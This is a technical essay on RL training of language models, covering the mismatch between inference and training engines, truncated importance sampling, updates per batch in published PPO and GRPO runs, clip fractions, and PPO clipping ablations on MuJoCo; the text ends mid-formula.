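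Many developers recompute $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in the training engine, which hides the mismatch. At $N = 1$ the logged ratio is one and the clip fraction is zero, as in a perfectly on-policy run, even though the responses came from $\mu_{\text{old}}$. TRL's shortcut has the same effect. To detect the mismatch, a developer has to save the inference engine's probabilities and compare them with the training engine's, usually by computing a KL divergence.

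Without a correction, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu_{\text{old}}}\Big[A \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

with samples from one distribution and log-probabilities from another. A baseline can then change the average gradient, because $\sum_y \mu_{\text{old}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is generally not zero.

As an example, suppose the model chooses between two tokens at every position. The inference engine gives each a probability of 0.50, while the training engine gives them 0.52 and 0.48. Then $k_t$ is either 1.04 or 0.96, which hardly looks alarming. But for a response of 10,000 tokens, half of each kind, the ratio for the whole response is

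$$(1.04 \times 0.96)^{5000} = 0.9984^{5000} \approx 0.0003.$$

The training engine assigns this response a probability about 3,000 times lower than the inference engine does. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the ratio would be 0.45. The KL divergence in this example is 0.0008 per token, close to the roughly 0.001 that Thinking Machines measured in a real training run.

The ratio for a whole response is also very unstable. If 5,050 of the 10,000 tokens are of the first kind instead of 5,000, a difference of one standard deviation, the ratio is 55 times larger. Weighting each response by this ratio would let a few responses dominate the gradient, so most corrections weight each token by its own $k_t$.

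Zheng and colleagues justify the token-level weights as a first-order approximation. If each token's full ratio is $1 + \delta_t$ with small $\delta_t$, the product over the response is roughly $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$. But in the example, the $\delta_t$ are $+0.04$ and $-0.04$ in equal numbers, so the approximation gives 1 when the true product is 0.0003. Small differences at each token are therefore not enough to justify the approximation for a long response, and the evidence for token-level weights has to come mostly from experiments.

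### Truncated importance sampling

Multiplying each token's gradient by $k_t$ corrects for having drawn that token from the wrong distribution, but $k_t$ has no upper limit. If the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.01 and the training engine gives it 0.30, its weight is 30, and a few such tokens can outweigh the rest of the batch. The noise in the corrected gradient depends on the average squared weight, $k_t^2$, which is 1 without the correction because every weight is 1. Yu and colleagues measured the probabilities in a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning and found that this average was above 20.

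Yao and colleagues propose truncated importance sampling, which caps the weight at a constant $C$. At $N = 1$, a token's contribution to the gradient becomes

$$\min(k_t, C)\; A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

With $C = 5$, the value Zheng and colleagues used, the token with a weight of 30 gets a weight of 5. The cap brings back some bias, but only on the tokens where the two engines' probabilities differ most.

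Yao and colleagues compared ordinary training with corrected training on Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model with 32 billion parameters, using 32 GPUs. The workshop version of their work, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that truncation improves training quality in standard BF16 training and keeps training stable when the inference engine uses aggressively reduced precision. For standard precision, then, the claim is that training gets better, which doesn't imply that the uncorrected run failed. (An uncorrected run by Zheng and colleagues at $N = 1$, with FP8 sampling, did collapse.)

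A fixed cap acts mostly on low-probability tokens. Yu and colleagues show that the same numerical disturbance changes $k_t$ a lot when the token's probability $p_t$ is low and barely changes it when $p_t$ is near one. Their alternative, $\min\big(k_t,\, 1 + \lambda(1 - p_t)\big)$, tightens the cap as $p_t$ rises, and the developer chooses $\lambda$. In tests on three mixture-of-experts models, it had the highest average over five mathematics benchmarks on each model, ahead of the fixed cap and the other corrections they tried. In their sensitivity tests, every positive $\lambda$ they tested beat the uncorrected run.

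### Making the two engines agree exactly

Developers can also remove the mismatch by making both engines do the same additions in the same order. The probabilities then match bit for bit, so $k_t$ is exactly one. If the weights match too, the samples are truly on-policy.

Thinking Machines tested this on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model and responses of up to 4,096 tokens. In the run without a correction, the reward collapsed partway through training, with a large spike in the loss around step 318. Importance weighting prevented the collapse, and so did bitwise-identical engines without weighting. The KL divergence between the engines was exactly zero in the bitwise run and stayed near 0.001 with occasional spikes in the weighted run. In the uncorrected run, it rose sharply at about the time the reward collapsed. The two stable runs suggest that the mismatch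 caused the collapse, because each dealt with the mismatch in a different way. The timing in the uncorrected run is weaker evidence, since the collapse could have caused the divergence to rise. Thinking Machines describes the training as nominally on-policy but doesn't give the number of updates per batch.

vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, from November 2025, describes a milder result. The vLLM developers and those of the training engine TorchTitan checked every kernel in the forward pass and made the two engines match bit for bit. They then trained Qwen3 1.7B, a small dense model, on grade-school mathematics problems for 100 steps. With different kernels in the two engines the reward was lower and rose more slowly, but they report no collapse. This does not contradict Thinking Machines' result, where training failed only after about 300 steps. Exact agreement was expensive, as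 the bitwise run was 2.4 times slower. Token-level weighting is far cheaper once both sets of probabilities are available, since it needs no further forward or backward pass.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the most direct test at $N = 1$. It compares ordinary vLLM with VeXact, an inference engine built to match the training engine bit for bit. The experiments used plain REINFORCE with one update per batch, so neither clipping nor sample reuse could affect the result. On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the vLLM run improved until step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its reward on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching 0.753 in training and 0.534 on AIME 2024. A dense model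 with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact. One update per batch is therefore not enough to keep training stable if the two engines' outputs differ.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) instead treats the mismatch as a failure of the optimisation that develops along with gradient noise, rather than as a fixed numerical defect. Its remedy is a learning-rate schedule that reacts when the average response length surges. This stabilised training, kept the mismatch down and outperformed standard importance sampling. Both accounts can be right. The VeXact runs show that removing the mismatch can prevent a collapse, but a small mismatch may still grow large only when the learning rate is unsuitable.

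### Why PPO's clip does not solve the problem

PPO's clip can't account for the mismatch when the old probabilities are recomputed, because it applies only to $\rho_t$, which is one at the first update however large $k_t$ is. With more updates per batch, the clip limits how far the model moves from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, but it doesn't reduce the gap between $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\mu_{\text{old}}$, which exists before the first update.

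Some developers instead use the inference engine's recorded probability as the old probability, which saves a forward pass. The ratio in the loss is then $k_t \rho_t$, which equals $k_t$ at $N = 1$, so the clip can act even on a batch's only update. The table shows the factor multiplying $A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ at that update, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $C = 5$.

| Method | $k_t = 30$, $A > 0$ | $k_t = 30$, $A < 0$ | $k_t = 0.5$, $A > 0$ | $k_t = 0.5$, $A < 0$ |
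|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed old probabilities, no correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recorded old probabilities, PPO's clip | 0 | 30 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Recomputed old probabilities, truncated weight | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the ratio is computed from recorded probabilities, the clip applies to numerical differences as if training had caused them. If a token has a ratio of 30 and a positive advantage, the clip removes its gradient, although no update has yet raised the token's probability. If the advantage is negative, the clip leaves the full weight of 30 on the gradient. Truncation limits the weight whatever the sign of the advantage.

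Recorded probabilities also break the earlier proof's assumption that both probabilities in the ratio come from the same arithmetic, so the choice of $\varepsilon$ can matter even at $N = 1$. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) trained with GRPO using recorded probabilities and one optimiser step per iteration. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average reward over the last five steps was 0.196 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, 0.467 with 0.4 and 0.514 with 0.6. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the three averages were between 0.241 and 0.268. They ran each setting only once, so some of the variation may be chance, but the large gap on the first model suggests that a narrow clip discarded useful gradients because of the mismatch.

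Clipping did not prevent collapse either. When Fakoor and colleagues sampled in FP8 and trained an 8-billion-parameter model in BF16, GRPO's reward peaked at 0.542 at step 16 and was below 0.1 from step 27 on, although none of the samples were stale. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) reports a similar case from Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company. In a run on GLM-5.2, clipping discarded about 45% of tokens, and the reward still collapsed around step 20. A run with bitwise-identical sampling and training engines clipped no tokens and stayed stable.

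The VeXact paper tested both sources of old probabilities with GRPO at $N = 4$, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, it fell to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero. The paper attributes the drop with recorded probabilities to the gradient still coming from the training engine, so an update that looks good there may not improve what the inference engine generates. In a small test, 17.3% of tokens had log-probabilities that moved against the sign of their advantage after an update, and with VeXact none did. Updates on other tokens could also cause such movements, so the support for this explanation comes from the comparison with VeXact.

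Corrections aimed at $k_t$ worked better in the same experiments. When the researchers combined truncated weights with a rule that rejects whole responses whose accumulated mismatch is too large, the reward closely followed that of the VeXact run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* also cites Marek and Ryabinin (2026), who found that corrections that work against staleness, including PPO's clip, fail under numerical mismatch.

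### Asynchronous training

In the setups described so far, sampling and training alternate, so the two engines always have the same weights. In asynchronous systems, the inference engine keeps sampling while the training engine updates the model, so neither has to wait. By the time a response reaches the training engine, the model may have gone through several updates. Zheng and colleagues note that a single response can even contain tokens from several versions of the model.

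Such a system can take one optimiser step on each rollout batch and then discard it. The count is $N = 1$, but the samples are off-policy anyway. Let $\theta_s$ be the weights that the inference engine used for a token, and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ the training engine's weights just before it updates on the batch. The full ratio then has three factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\theta_s}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\theta_s}}{\mu_{\theta_s}}}_{\text{mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\theta_s}}}_{\text{lag}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{updates on this batch}}.$$

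The last two together are the staleness. Only the last one is certain to equal one at $N = 1$.

Suppose the engines agree exactly, and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the inference engine sampled it. After five updates on other batches, its probability is 0.13. If the developer recomputes the old probability at this point, the logged ratio is $0.13/0.13 = 1$ and the clip does nothing, although the true ratio is $0.13/0.10 = 1.3$. If the developer uses the recorded 0.10, the ratio in the loss is 1.3, and with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, the clip removes the token's gradient.

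The training library verl avoids having to choose by keeping three policies apart: the one that sampled the responses, the one at the start of the update, and the current one. It clips the ratio of the current policy to the one at the start of the update, and corrects separately for the difference between that policy and the sampling policy. The correction weight is $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu_{\theta_s}$, the product of mismatch and lag, so a developer can't tell from a large weight which of them is responsible. To separate the two, the developer would have to run the responses through the training engine with the older weights $\theta_s$, or use bitwise-identical engines, which make the mismatch factor one and leave only the lag.

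## How many updates published training runs take, and how often they clip

Readers can usually work out $N$, the number of updates per batch, from published training details, and so tell whether clipping could have taken effect. They can't infer $N$ from the algorithm's name, because runs labelled PPO take from 1 to 64 updates per batch and runs labelled GRPO take from 1 to 16.

### Updates per batch in published runs

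Early work on fine-tuning language models with human preferences made several updates per rollout batch. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters for four epochs per batch, reusing each sample, with one mini-batch per epoch, so $N = 4$. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) also reports four epochs but no mini-batch size, so $N$ is at least 4. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models for a single epoch per batch but split each batch into eight mini-batches, so $N = 8$.

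*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for methods that learn from human feedback, used two epochs of two mini-batches, or four updates per batch. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) used four epochs of 16 mini-batches, or 64 updates per batch. It made 10,000 updates from 80,000 responses, while InstructGPT made 4,000 from 256,000.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, states that the model "only has a single update following each exploration stage". The paper's pseudocode has an inner loop that can repeat the update on the same responses, so a single update means running that loop once. One pass could include several mini-batch steps, but the plain reading is one optimiser step, and Hugging Face read it that way when it built TRL's shortcut. On that reading, clipping had no effect in the run that made GRPO known, which took a 7-billion-parameter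 model to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes PPO runs that also used $N = 1$, with a batch of 64 prompts and a mini-batch of 64. In *Thinking Seeds*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clip limit. They used one update per batch in their main runs and note that the ratios then equal one.

Large reasoning models tend to be trained with several updates per rollout batch, because big models and long responses need large batches to keep the hardware busy, and these are then split into mini-batches. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports splitting rollouts of 8,192 responses into 16 mini-batches "to accelerate training". *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such splitting as standard practice and uses four mini-batches. Its algorithm, GSPO, clips whole responses instead of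 tokens.

| Run | Algorithm | Rollout batch | Mini-batch | Epochs | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | PPO | 1,024 | 1,024 | 4 | 4 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 1.3B model | PPO | 512 | not stated | 4 | at least 4 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | PPO | 512 | 64 | 1 | 8 |
| *AlpacaFarm* | PPO | 512 | 256 | 2 | 4 |
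| *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* | PPO | 512 | 32 | 4 | 64 |
| *DeepSeekMath* | GRPO | 1,024 (unit not stated) | whole batch | 1 | **1** |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | PPO | 64 prompts | 64 prompts | 1 | **1** |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, first RL stage | GRPO | 8,192 | 512 | 1 | 16 |
| Zheng and colleagues, GSPO paper | GSPO and GRPO | not stated | a quarter of the batch | not stated | 4 if one epoch |
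| Yang and colleagues, main runs | DAPO | 32 prompts | 32 prompts | 1 | **1** |
| Yang and colleagues, clipping measurement | not stated | 512 (unit not stated) | 32 | not stated | 16 if one epoch |

In the three runs with $N = 1$ in bold, the clip could not act on fresh samples if the training software computed the old probabilities. The clip could act on fresh samples in all the other runs. Yang and colleagues call both of their settings "on-policy", including the one with 16 mini-batches per batch, so neither that label nor the algorithm's name is a reliable guide to whether the clip can act.

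*Thinking Seeds* also provides a check on the theory. In its method, the current model continues a response that an earlier checkpoint began, and one version trains on both parts. That version makes only one update per batch, but the earlier checkpoint's tokens have ratios different from one. Yang and colleagues found that clipping was concentrated on those tokens and vanished toward the end of the response, which the current model had written.

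In TRL, $N$ can exceed 1 even with the default of one pass over a batch, because `steps_per_generation` can also raise it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example configuration with `steps_per_generation=4`, meant to reuse each batch for several gradient steps. $N$ therefore depends on the number of passes, the steps per generation and the gradient accumulation.

### How often the clip acts

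Yang and colleagues split batches of 512 into mini-batches of 32 and measured the share of tokens clipped in each tenth of the response. It rose from about 1.8 tokens in 10,000 near the beginning to about 2.8 near the end. At those rates, less than one token is clipped on average in a 3,000-token response. Ahmadian and colleagues, who compared PPO with REINFORCE on language models in 2024, also saw little clipping, at a rate below 5%.

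Clipping mostly affects uncertain tokens, partly because a probability cannot exceed one. A token with an old probability of 0.98 can reach a ratio of at most 1.02, and with DAPO's upper limit of 1.28, no token with an old probability above 0.78 can pass the limit. Near-certain tokens can cross the *lower* limit, but only after a very large change in the logits.

Higher entropy may also explain why clipping happens late in responses. In the run with mini-batches, entropy and the clip fraction both rose along the response, while in the run at $N = 1$ entropy fell. Yang and colleagues connect the late clipping to their theoretical error bound, which grows with position. The error arises because a token's ratio corrects for the choice of that token but not for the older model having written everything before it. That error is real, but higher entropy would produce more clipping at any position.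 The two runs also differed in batch size (32 against 512), so comparing them can't separate these explanations.

GSPO clips far more. It uses one ratio for each response, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

Averaging over hundreds of tokens keeps $s_i$ very close to one, so the clipping range has to be tiny. In the GSPO paper, Zheng and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, using clipping ranges of 0.9997 to 1.0004 for GSPO and 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO. The fractions of tokens clipped under the two methods differed by two orders of magnitude, and adjusting the ranges did not remove the gap.

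If every token in a 1,000-token response with a positive advantage has a ratio of 1.0005, the response's ratio is also 1.0005, and GSPO removes the gradient of all 1,000 tokens while GRPO removes none. If instead one token has a ratio of 1.3 and the rest have a ratio of 1, GRPO removes that token's gradient, but GSPO removes none because the response's ratio is only 1.00026.

*DCPO* (2025), which proposes a competing clipping rule, puts GSPO's losses at more than 10% of the responses with a non-zero advantage. If the share of tokens is similar, two orders of magnitude less would put GRPO at around 0.1%, several times what Yang and colleagues measured. That would not be surprising for a mixture-of-experts model. The GSPO paper reports that after each update, about 10% of the experts that process a given response change, which makes token ratios jump for reasons that have little to do with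 what the model has learned. (For their GRPO runs, Zheng and colleagues had to store the old model's choice of experts and reuse it when computing the ratios.)

*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) gives a lower figure, with 4.6% of ratios above the upper limit at $\varepsilon = 0.0004$. This differs from a clip fraction because it includes responses above the upper limit with negative advantages, which keep their gradient, and leaves out responses below the lower limit.

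GSPO clipped far more tokens than GRPO but learned faster for the same compute. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. The two algorithms differ in the ratio, the unit of clipping and the clipping range, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping, but it does show that a high clip fraction need not hurt learning. The difference between the algorithms must come from reusing each batch after its first update, because on that update $s_i = 1$ and their gradients are identical (GSPO's exponent $1/|y_i|$ takes the place of GRPO's length normalisation).

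### Clip ranges on the wrong scale

A clip fraction near 0% or 100% can result from a clip limit that doesn't match how the ratio is computed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning failures, warns that copying the token-level $\varepsilon = 0.2$ into GSPO leaves almost nothing clipped, because the average token's probability in a response would have to change by 20%. Forgetting to normalise the ratio for length has the opposite effect, and in practice a limit of 1.2 then clips nearly everything. In the example above, the product of 1,000 ratios of 1.0005 is about 1.65, which exceeds that limit.

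The TRL example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* seems to contain the first of these mistakes. It uses GSPO's response-level ratio with four steps per generation and `epsilon=0.2`. A developer who copied it would reuse every batch with clipping enabled but almost never triggered.

Whether the ratio covers one token or the whole response also matters for *DeepSeek-R1*, where $\varepsilon$ was 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage. The lower limit is then $-9$, which no ratio can reach, so clipping never removes the gradient when the advantage is negative. The upper limit is 11, which is very loose for single tokens, since a token with an old probability above 0.09 can't become 11 times more likely. But the paper's formula uses the ratio for the whole response. If the code did the same, a response of 10,000 tokens would pass 11 once its tokens had an average ratio of 1.00024,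 which is tighter than GSPO's upper limit.

The token-level reading is more likely, because the GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* uses token ratios.

*DeepSeek-R1* adds that the clip ratio is crucial, since a lower value can cut the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one may cause instability. The paper presents this as practical experience and doesn't support it with clip fractions or a comparison of runs.

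### What settings and clip fractions leave open

The table shows in which runs the clip could act, and the runs at $N = 1$ show that training can succeed without it. The table doesn't show whether clipping kept the runs with more updates stable, because it includes no matching runs without the clip.

Published settings are also chosen from those that worked. *AlpacaFarm* tuned its settings partly for stability, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports using one epoch per batch because training was unstable with several. The rows differ in response length as well as $N$. Responses had 24 tokens in the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, at most 128 in the run with 64 updates per batch, and up to 32,768 in the first stage of *DeepSeek-R1*. The run with 64 updates is therefore little evidence of how many updates per batch would work with long responses.

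A low clip fraction measured with the clip switched on doesn't show that clipping hardly matters. *Rethinking GSPO* relies on such a measurement, 4.6%, when it attributes GSPO's stability mainly to the form of the ratio and not to aggressive clipping. Once the clip removes a token's gradient, that token no longer contributes to updates that would move its own probability further and, because all tokens share the same weights, affect other tokens too. Without the clip, more tokens might pass the limit, and by a wider margin, so the fraction might be low because the clip works.

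The clip fraction also doesn't measure how much each token contributes to the gradient. Suppose that 9,998 tokens have a probability of 0.98 and a ratio of 1, while two have risen in probability from 0.01 to 0.10, and that all have advantages of the same size. The gradient with respect to a token's own score, before the model turns scores into probabilities, is proportional to its ratio times $1 - p$. That is 0.02 for each of the 9,998 tokens and $10 \times 0.9 = 9$ for each of the other two. Without clipping, those two would supply 18 out of a total of about 218, or 8%. If their advantages are positive, clipping removes this contribution, although the clip fraction is only 0.02%.

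The numbers in this example are invented, and real clipped tokens may be much less extreme. Most could be just past the limit, where losing their gradients would make no visible difference. A clip fraction of 0.02% is consistent with both cases, so you would need a second run with the same $N$ and no clipping to tell them apart.

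## Clipping in games and robot control, where batches are reused many times

The claim that clipping stabilises training goes back to an experiment in the paper that introduced PPO. Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots with and without the clip at the same $N$, a comparison that can't be made from published language-model settings. They used far more updates per batch than language-model developers do.

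### The original ablation

The experiment used seven tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, such as making a one-legged robot hop. The policy was a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained from scratch. Each batch held 2,048 time steps, split into mini-batches of 64 and reused for 10 epochs, so

$$N = 10 \times \frac{2048}{64} = 320.$$

Over a million time steps this comes to about 156,000 updates, of which only 488 were on-policy.

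Schulman and colleagues rescaled the rewards on each task so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. They then averaged the scores over 21 runs, three per task.

| Limit on drift | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.76 |
| Clipping, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 0.82 |
| Clipping, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 0.70 |
| KL penalty toward the old policy, fixed coefficient (four values) | 0.62 to 0.72 |
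| KL penalty toward the old policy, adaptive coefficient (three targets) | 0.68 to 0.74 |

Clipping's reputation comes from the gap between −0.39 and 0.82. But the average of −0.39 is negative because of one task, HalfCheetah, where the policy ended up much worse than random. If the other six tasks averaged 0.5, HalfCheetah must have scored about −5.7, and if they averaged 0, about −2.7. Both cases fit the published average, but they imply very different failure rates for training without a limit.

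The worst KL penalty scored 0.08 less than the worst clip range, while the runs with no limit scored at least a full point below both. The table is therefore good evidence that something had to limit drift at these settings, but much weaker evidence that it had to be the clip. Schulman and colleagues searched over clip ranges and penalty strengths but kept the learning rate at 0.0003 in every run, so the runs with no limit might have worked at a lower rate.

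They also took several steps on the plain log-probability loss, and reported results similar to or worse than those with no limit. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a much larger comparison, varied the policy loss together with the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. It recommends PPO's loss, and suggests that some of the others did badly because they couldn't handle data that become off-policy within an iteration. But the losses it compares differ in more than the clip, so the results don't show how much of PPO's advantage comes from clipping.

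### Checking the algebra in code

At the other extreme, $N = 1$, PPO with a critic should reduce to the older algorithm A2C, according to the proof. Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A2C is a special case of PPO* by running both algorithms from the Stable-Baselines3 library on CartPole, a toy task in which the policy balances a pole on a moving cart.

They changed seven of PPO's settings to match A2C's. The optimiser became RMSprop, with a learning rate of 0.0007 and batches of five time steps. They set $\lambda = 1$ in the advantage estimate and turned off advantage rescaling and clipping of the critic's loss. They also trained for one epoch per batch, with the whole batch as a single mini-batch, so $N = 1$. They left the policy clip on at the library's default range.

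After 3,000 time steps, or 600 updates, they printed the sum of the weights in each of the network's 12 parameter arrays, to four decimals. All 12 sums were the same for the two algorithms. Different weights can have equal sums, but this is very unlikely in all 12 arrays after 600 updates. They used only one random seed, which would be far too few to support a claim about performance. It is reasonable for a claim that two programs do the same thing, since even a small systematic difference in the gradients would probably have shown up in the sums.

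The proof requires both a single update epoch and a batch that is not split into mini-batches, but Huang and colleagues at first mention only the single epoch and add the second condition later.

They also point out that earlier comparisons between PPO and A2C in fact compared two sets of PPO settings. For example, the original PPO paper tested both algorithms on 49 Atari games. Measured by average reward over training, PPO won 30 games, A2C won 1, and a third algorithm won the rest. PPO used 1,024 time steps per batch, mini-batches of 256 and three epochs, which gives 12 updates per batch ($N = 12$). Going from A2C to PPO therefore added the clip and eleven more updates per batch at the same time, along with other changes. PPO's better results on games are evidence for all these changes together, and reuse may well account for much of the gain.

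### How far the ratios go

The clip does not strictly bound the ratios. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) measured the ratios on robot control tasks after the last update on each batch, using $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on every task, and on three tasks more than 30% of all ratios were outside the clipping range.

The cause is the shared weights, and Wang and colleagues give a condition for when these do harm. Let $g$ be the gradient of the whole clipped objective, and suppose that one sample with a positive advantage is already clipped. It contributes nothing to $g$, but a small step along $g$ still changes its ratio at the rate

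$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\, \rho_t(\theta + \beta g)\Big|_{\beta = 0} = g \cdot \nabla_\theta \rho_t.$$

Updates from other samples can push a clipped sample's probability ratio further outside the clipping range. For a sample with positive advantage, a small gradient step does this when the gradient of the objective has a positive inner product with the gradient of the sample's ratio. For a negative advantage, it does so when the inner product is negative. Wang and colleagues checked over a million samples and found that this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. Momentum in the optimiser can also push the ratio further out.

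Even a perfect limit on the ratio would not be a trust region in the usual sense, because it constrains only the sampled action. Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and samples the first. If training leaves the first at 0.5 but lowers the third to one in a million, the sampled action's ratio is exactly 1, while the KL divergence from the old policy is about 2.3. Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the ratio stays in range.

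When training is well tuned, the policy usually doesn't change much between updates. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that PPO's largest probability ratios regularly exceeded the clipping limit, but the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. They argue that this is largely due to the optimiser. The first step on each batch is the same with or without clipping, so its size depends on the learning rate and how steep the objective is.

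When training goes wrong, clipping may not limit the probability ratios. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) reports that the ratios of clipped PPO on MuJoCo tasks diverge toward infinity and zero before the policy collapses. The researchers had to cap the ratios at $10^{12}$ to plot their averages.

### Removing the clip, with and without retuning

Engstrom and colleagues then asked whether PPO's success came from the clip at all. They list nine details of the standard PPO code that the original paper barely mentions or omits, including reward scaling, normalised observations, a falling learning rate and gradient-norm clipping. They trained a version that could use these details but set $\varepsilon$ to $10^{32}$, which effectively removed the ratio clip. They trained each policy for 10 epochs on each batch of 2,048 time steps, so $N$ was at least 10. The table gives mean rewards over at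 least 80 trained policies, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | PPO | PPO without the clip | Policy learning rate, PPO | Policy learning rate, no clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 (3,157–3,426) | 2,867 (2,701–3,024) | 0.0004 | 0.0000725 |
| Hopper | 2,513 (2,391–2,632) | 2,371 (2,316–2,424) | 0.0003 | 0.00006 |
| Humanoid | 806 (785–827) | 831 (798–869) | 0.00015 | 0.00002 |

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the clip is not necessary for high performance. The results on Hopper and Humanoid are consistent with this, since the intervals with and without the clip overlap. On Walker2d the intervals don't overlap, and the version without the clip earned 13% less reward. Keeping the clip but dropping the code-level details gave lower rewards than dropping the clip on all three tasks (2,735 on Walker2d, 2,142 on Hopper and 674 on Humanoid).

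The last two columns matter most for stability. Engstrom and colleagues tuned each version separately, and the best learning rates were 5 to 7.5 times lower without the clip. The version without the clip also used gradient-norm clipping, which their PPO runs apparently did not. So the lower learning rate and the gradient-norm clipping still limited how far the policy could move. The tuning for this version also covered which code-level details to use, while PPO used a fixed standard set.

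Wang and colleagues got the opposite result. They removed the clip from the standard PPO code, and in a separate test loosened it to $\varepsilon = 0.6$. Both versions failed on all their tasks, with rewards that fluctuated wildly and much larger ratios than PPO's. They call the clip's effect "critical and indispensable". (They also say that removing it turns PPO into A2C, which is true only at $N = 1$. The very large ratios suggest that their version made many updates per batch.)

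I see little conflict between the two results. Removing the clip can wreck training when the other settings were tuned with it in place, but retuning those settings can recover most or all of the lost performance, largely through smaller steps. Wang and colleagues don't describe any retuning for the versions that failed.

A stricter limit on policy changes can also help. Wang and colleagues' algorithm uses the KL divergence to determine when to limit an update, then pushes the policy back instead of only removing the gradient. It reached a set reward with 54% of the samples PPO needed on Walker2d and 62% on Hopper.

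### Stopping early instead of clipping

Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, dropped the clip without falling back on a very small learning rate. Their algorithm, early stopping policy optimization (ESPO), maximises the unclipped $\rho_t A_t$ and after each epoch checks the average distance of the ratios from one:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{t=1}^{M} |\rho_t - 1|.$$

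Here $M$ is the number of samples in the check. If $\Delta$ exceeds 0.25, the algorithm abandons the batch and collects a new one. Otherwise it continues, for up to 20 epochs. With batches of 2,048 and mini-batches of 32, that allows as many as 1,280 updates if each epoch is a full pass. The algorithm in effect adjusts $N$ for every batch.

ESPO and clipping behave differently when a few samples' ratios move far from 1. Suppose all advantages are positive, 90 samples have a ratio of 1.1 and 10 have a ratio of 3. Clipping removes the gradient of the 10 but keeps training on the 90, which may push the ratios of the 10 further from 1. ESPO computes $\Delta = 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.29$ and stops training on all 100.

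Sun and colleagues ran five seeds per task and plotted the returns without tabulating them. ESPO beat PPO by a wide margin on four MuJoCo tasks (Ant, Humanoid, HumanoidStandup and Walker2d) and on three humanoid tasks from another suite, although they had tuned PPO's clip range and lowered its learning rate over training. On Ant, PPO did best with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which is supposed to keep ratios between 0.9 and 1.1, but the ratios ranged from 0.007 to 4.48. ESPO kept them in a much narrower range.

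The gain probably comes from early stopping. Another of their baselines kept PPO's clip but also stopped early, using an estimate of the KL divergence, and it did much better than ordinary PPO on four tasks. Early stopping therefore helps with or without the clip. On Ant, however, ESPO with a single worker did worse than PPO with ten parallel workers, and the two were about equal when each had ten.

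The theory behind the stopping rule is weaker than the results. Sun and colleagues prove that the new policy's improvement is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big( \mathbb{E}[\rho_t A_t] - \frac{\gamma\, \xi}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\,|\rho_t - 1| \Big),$$

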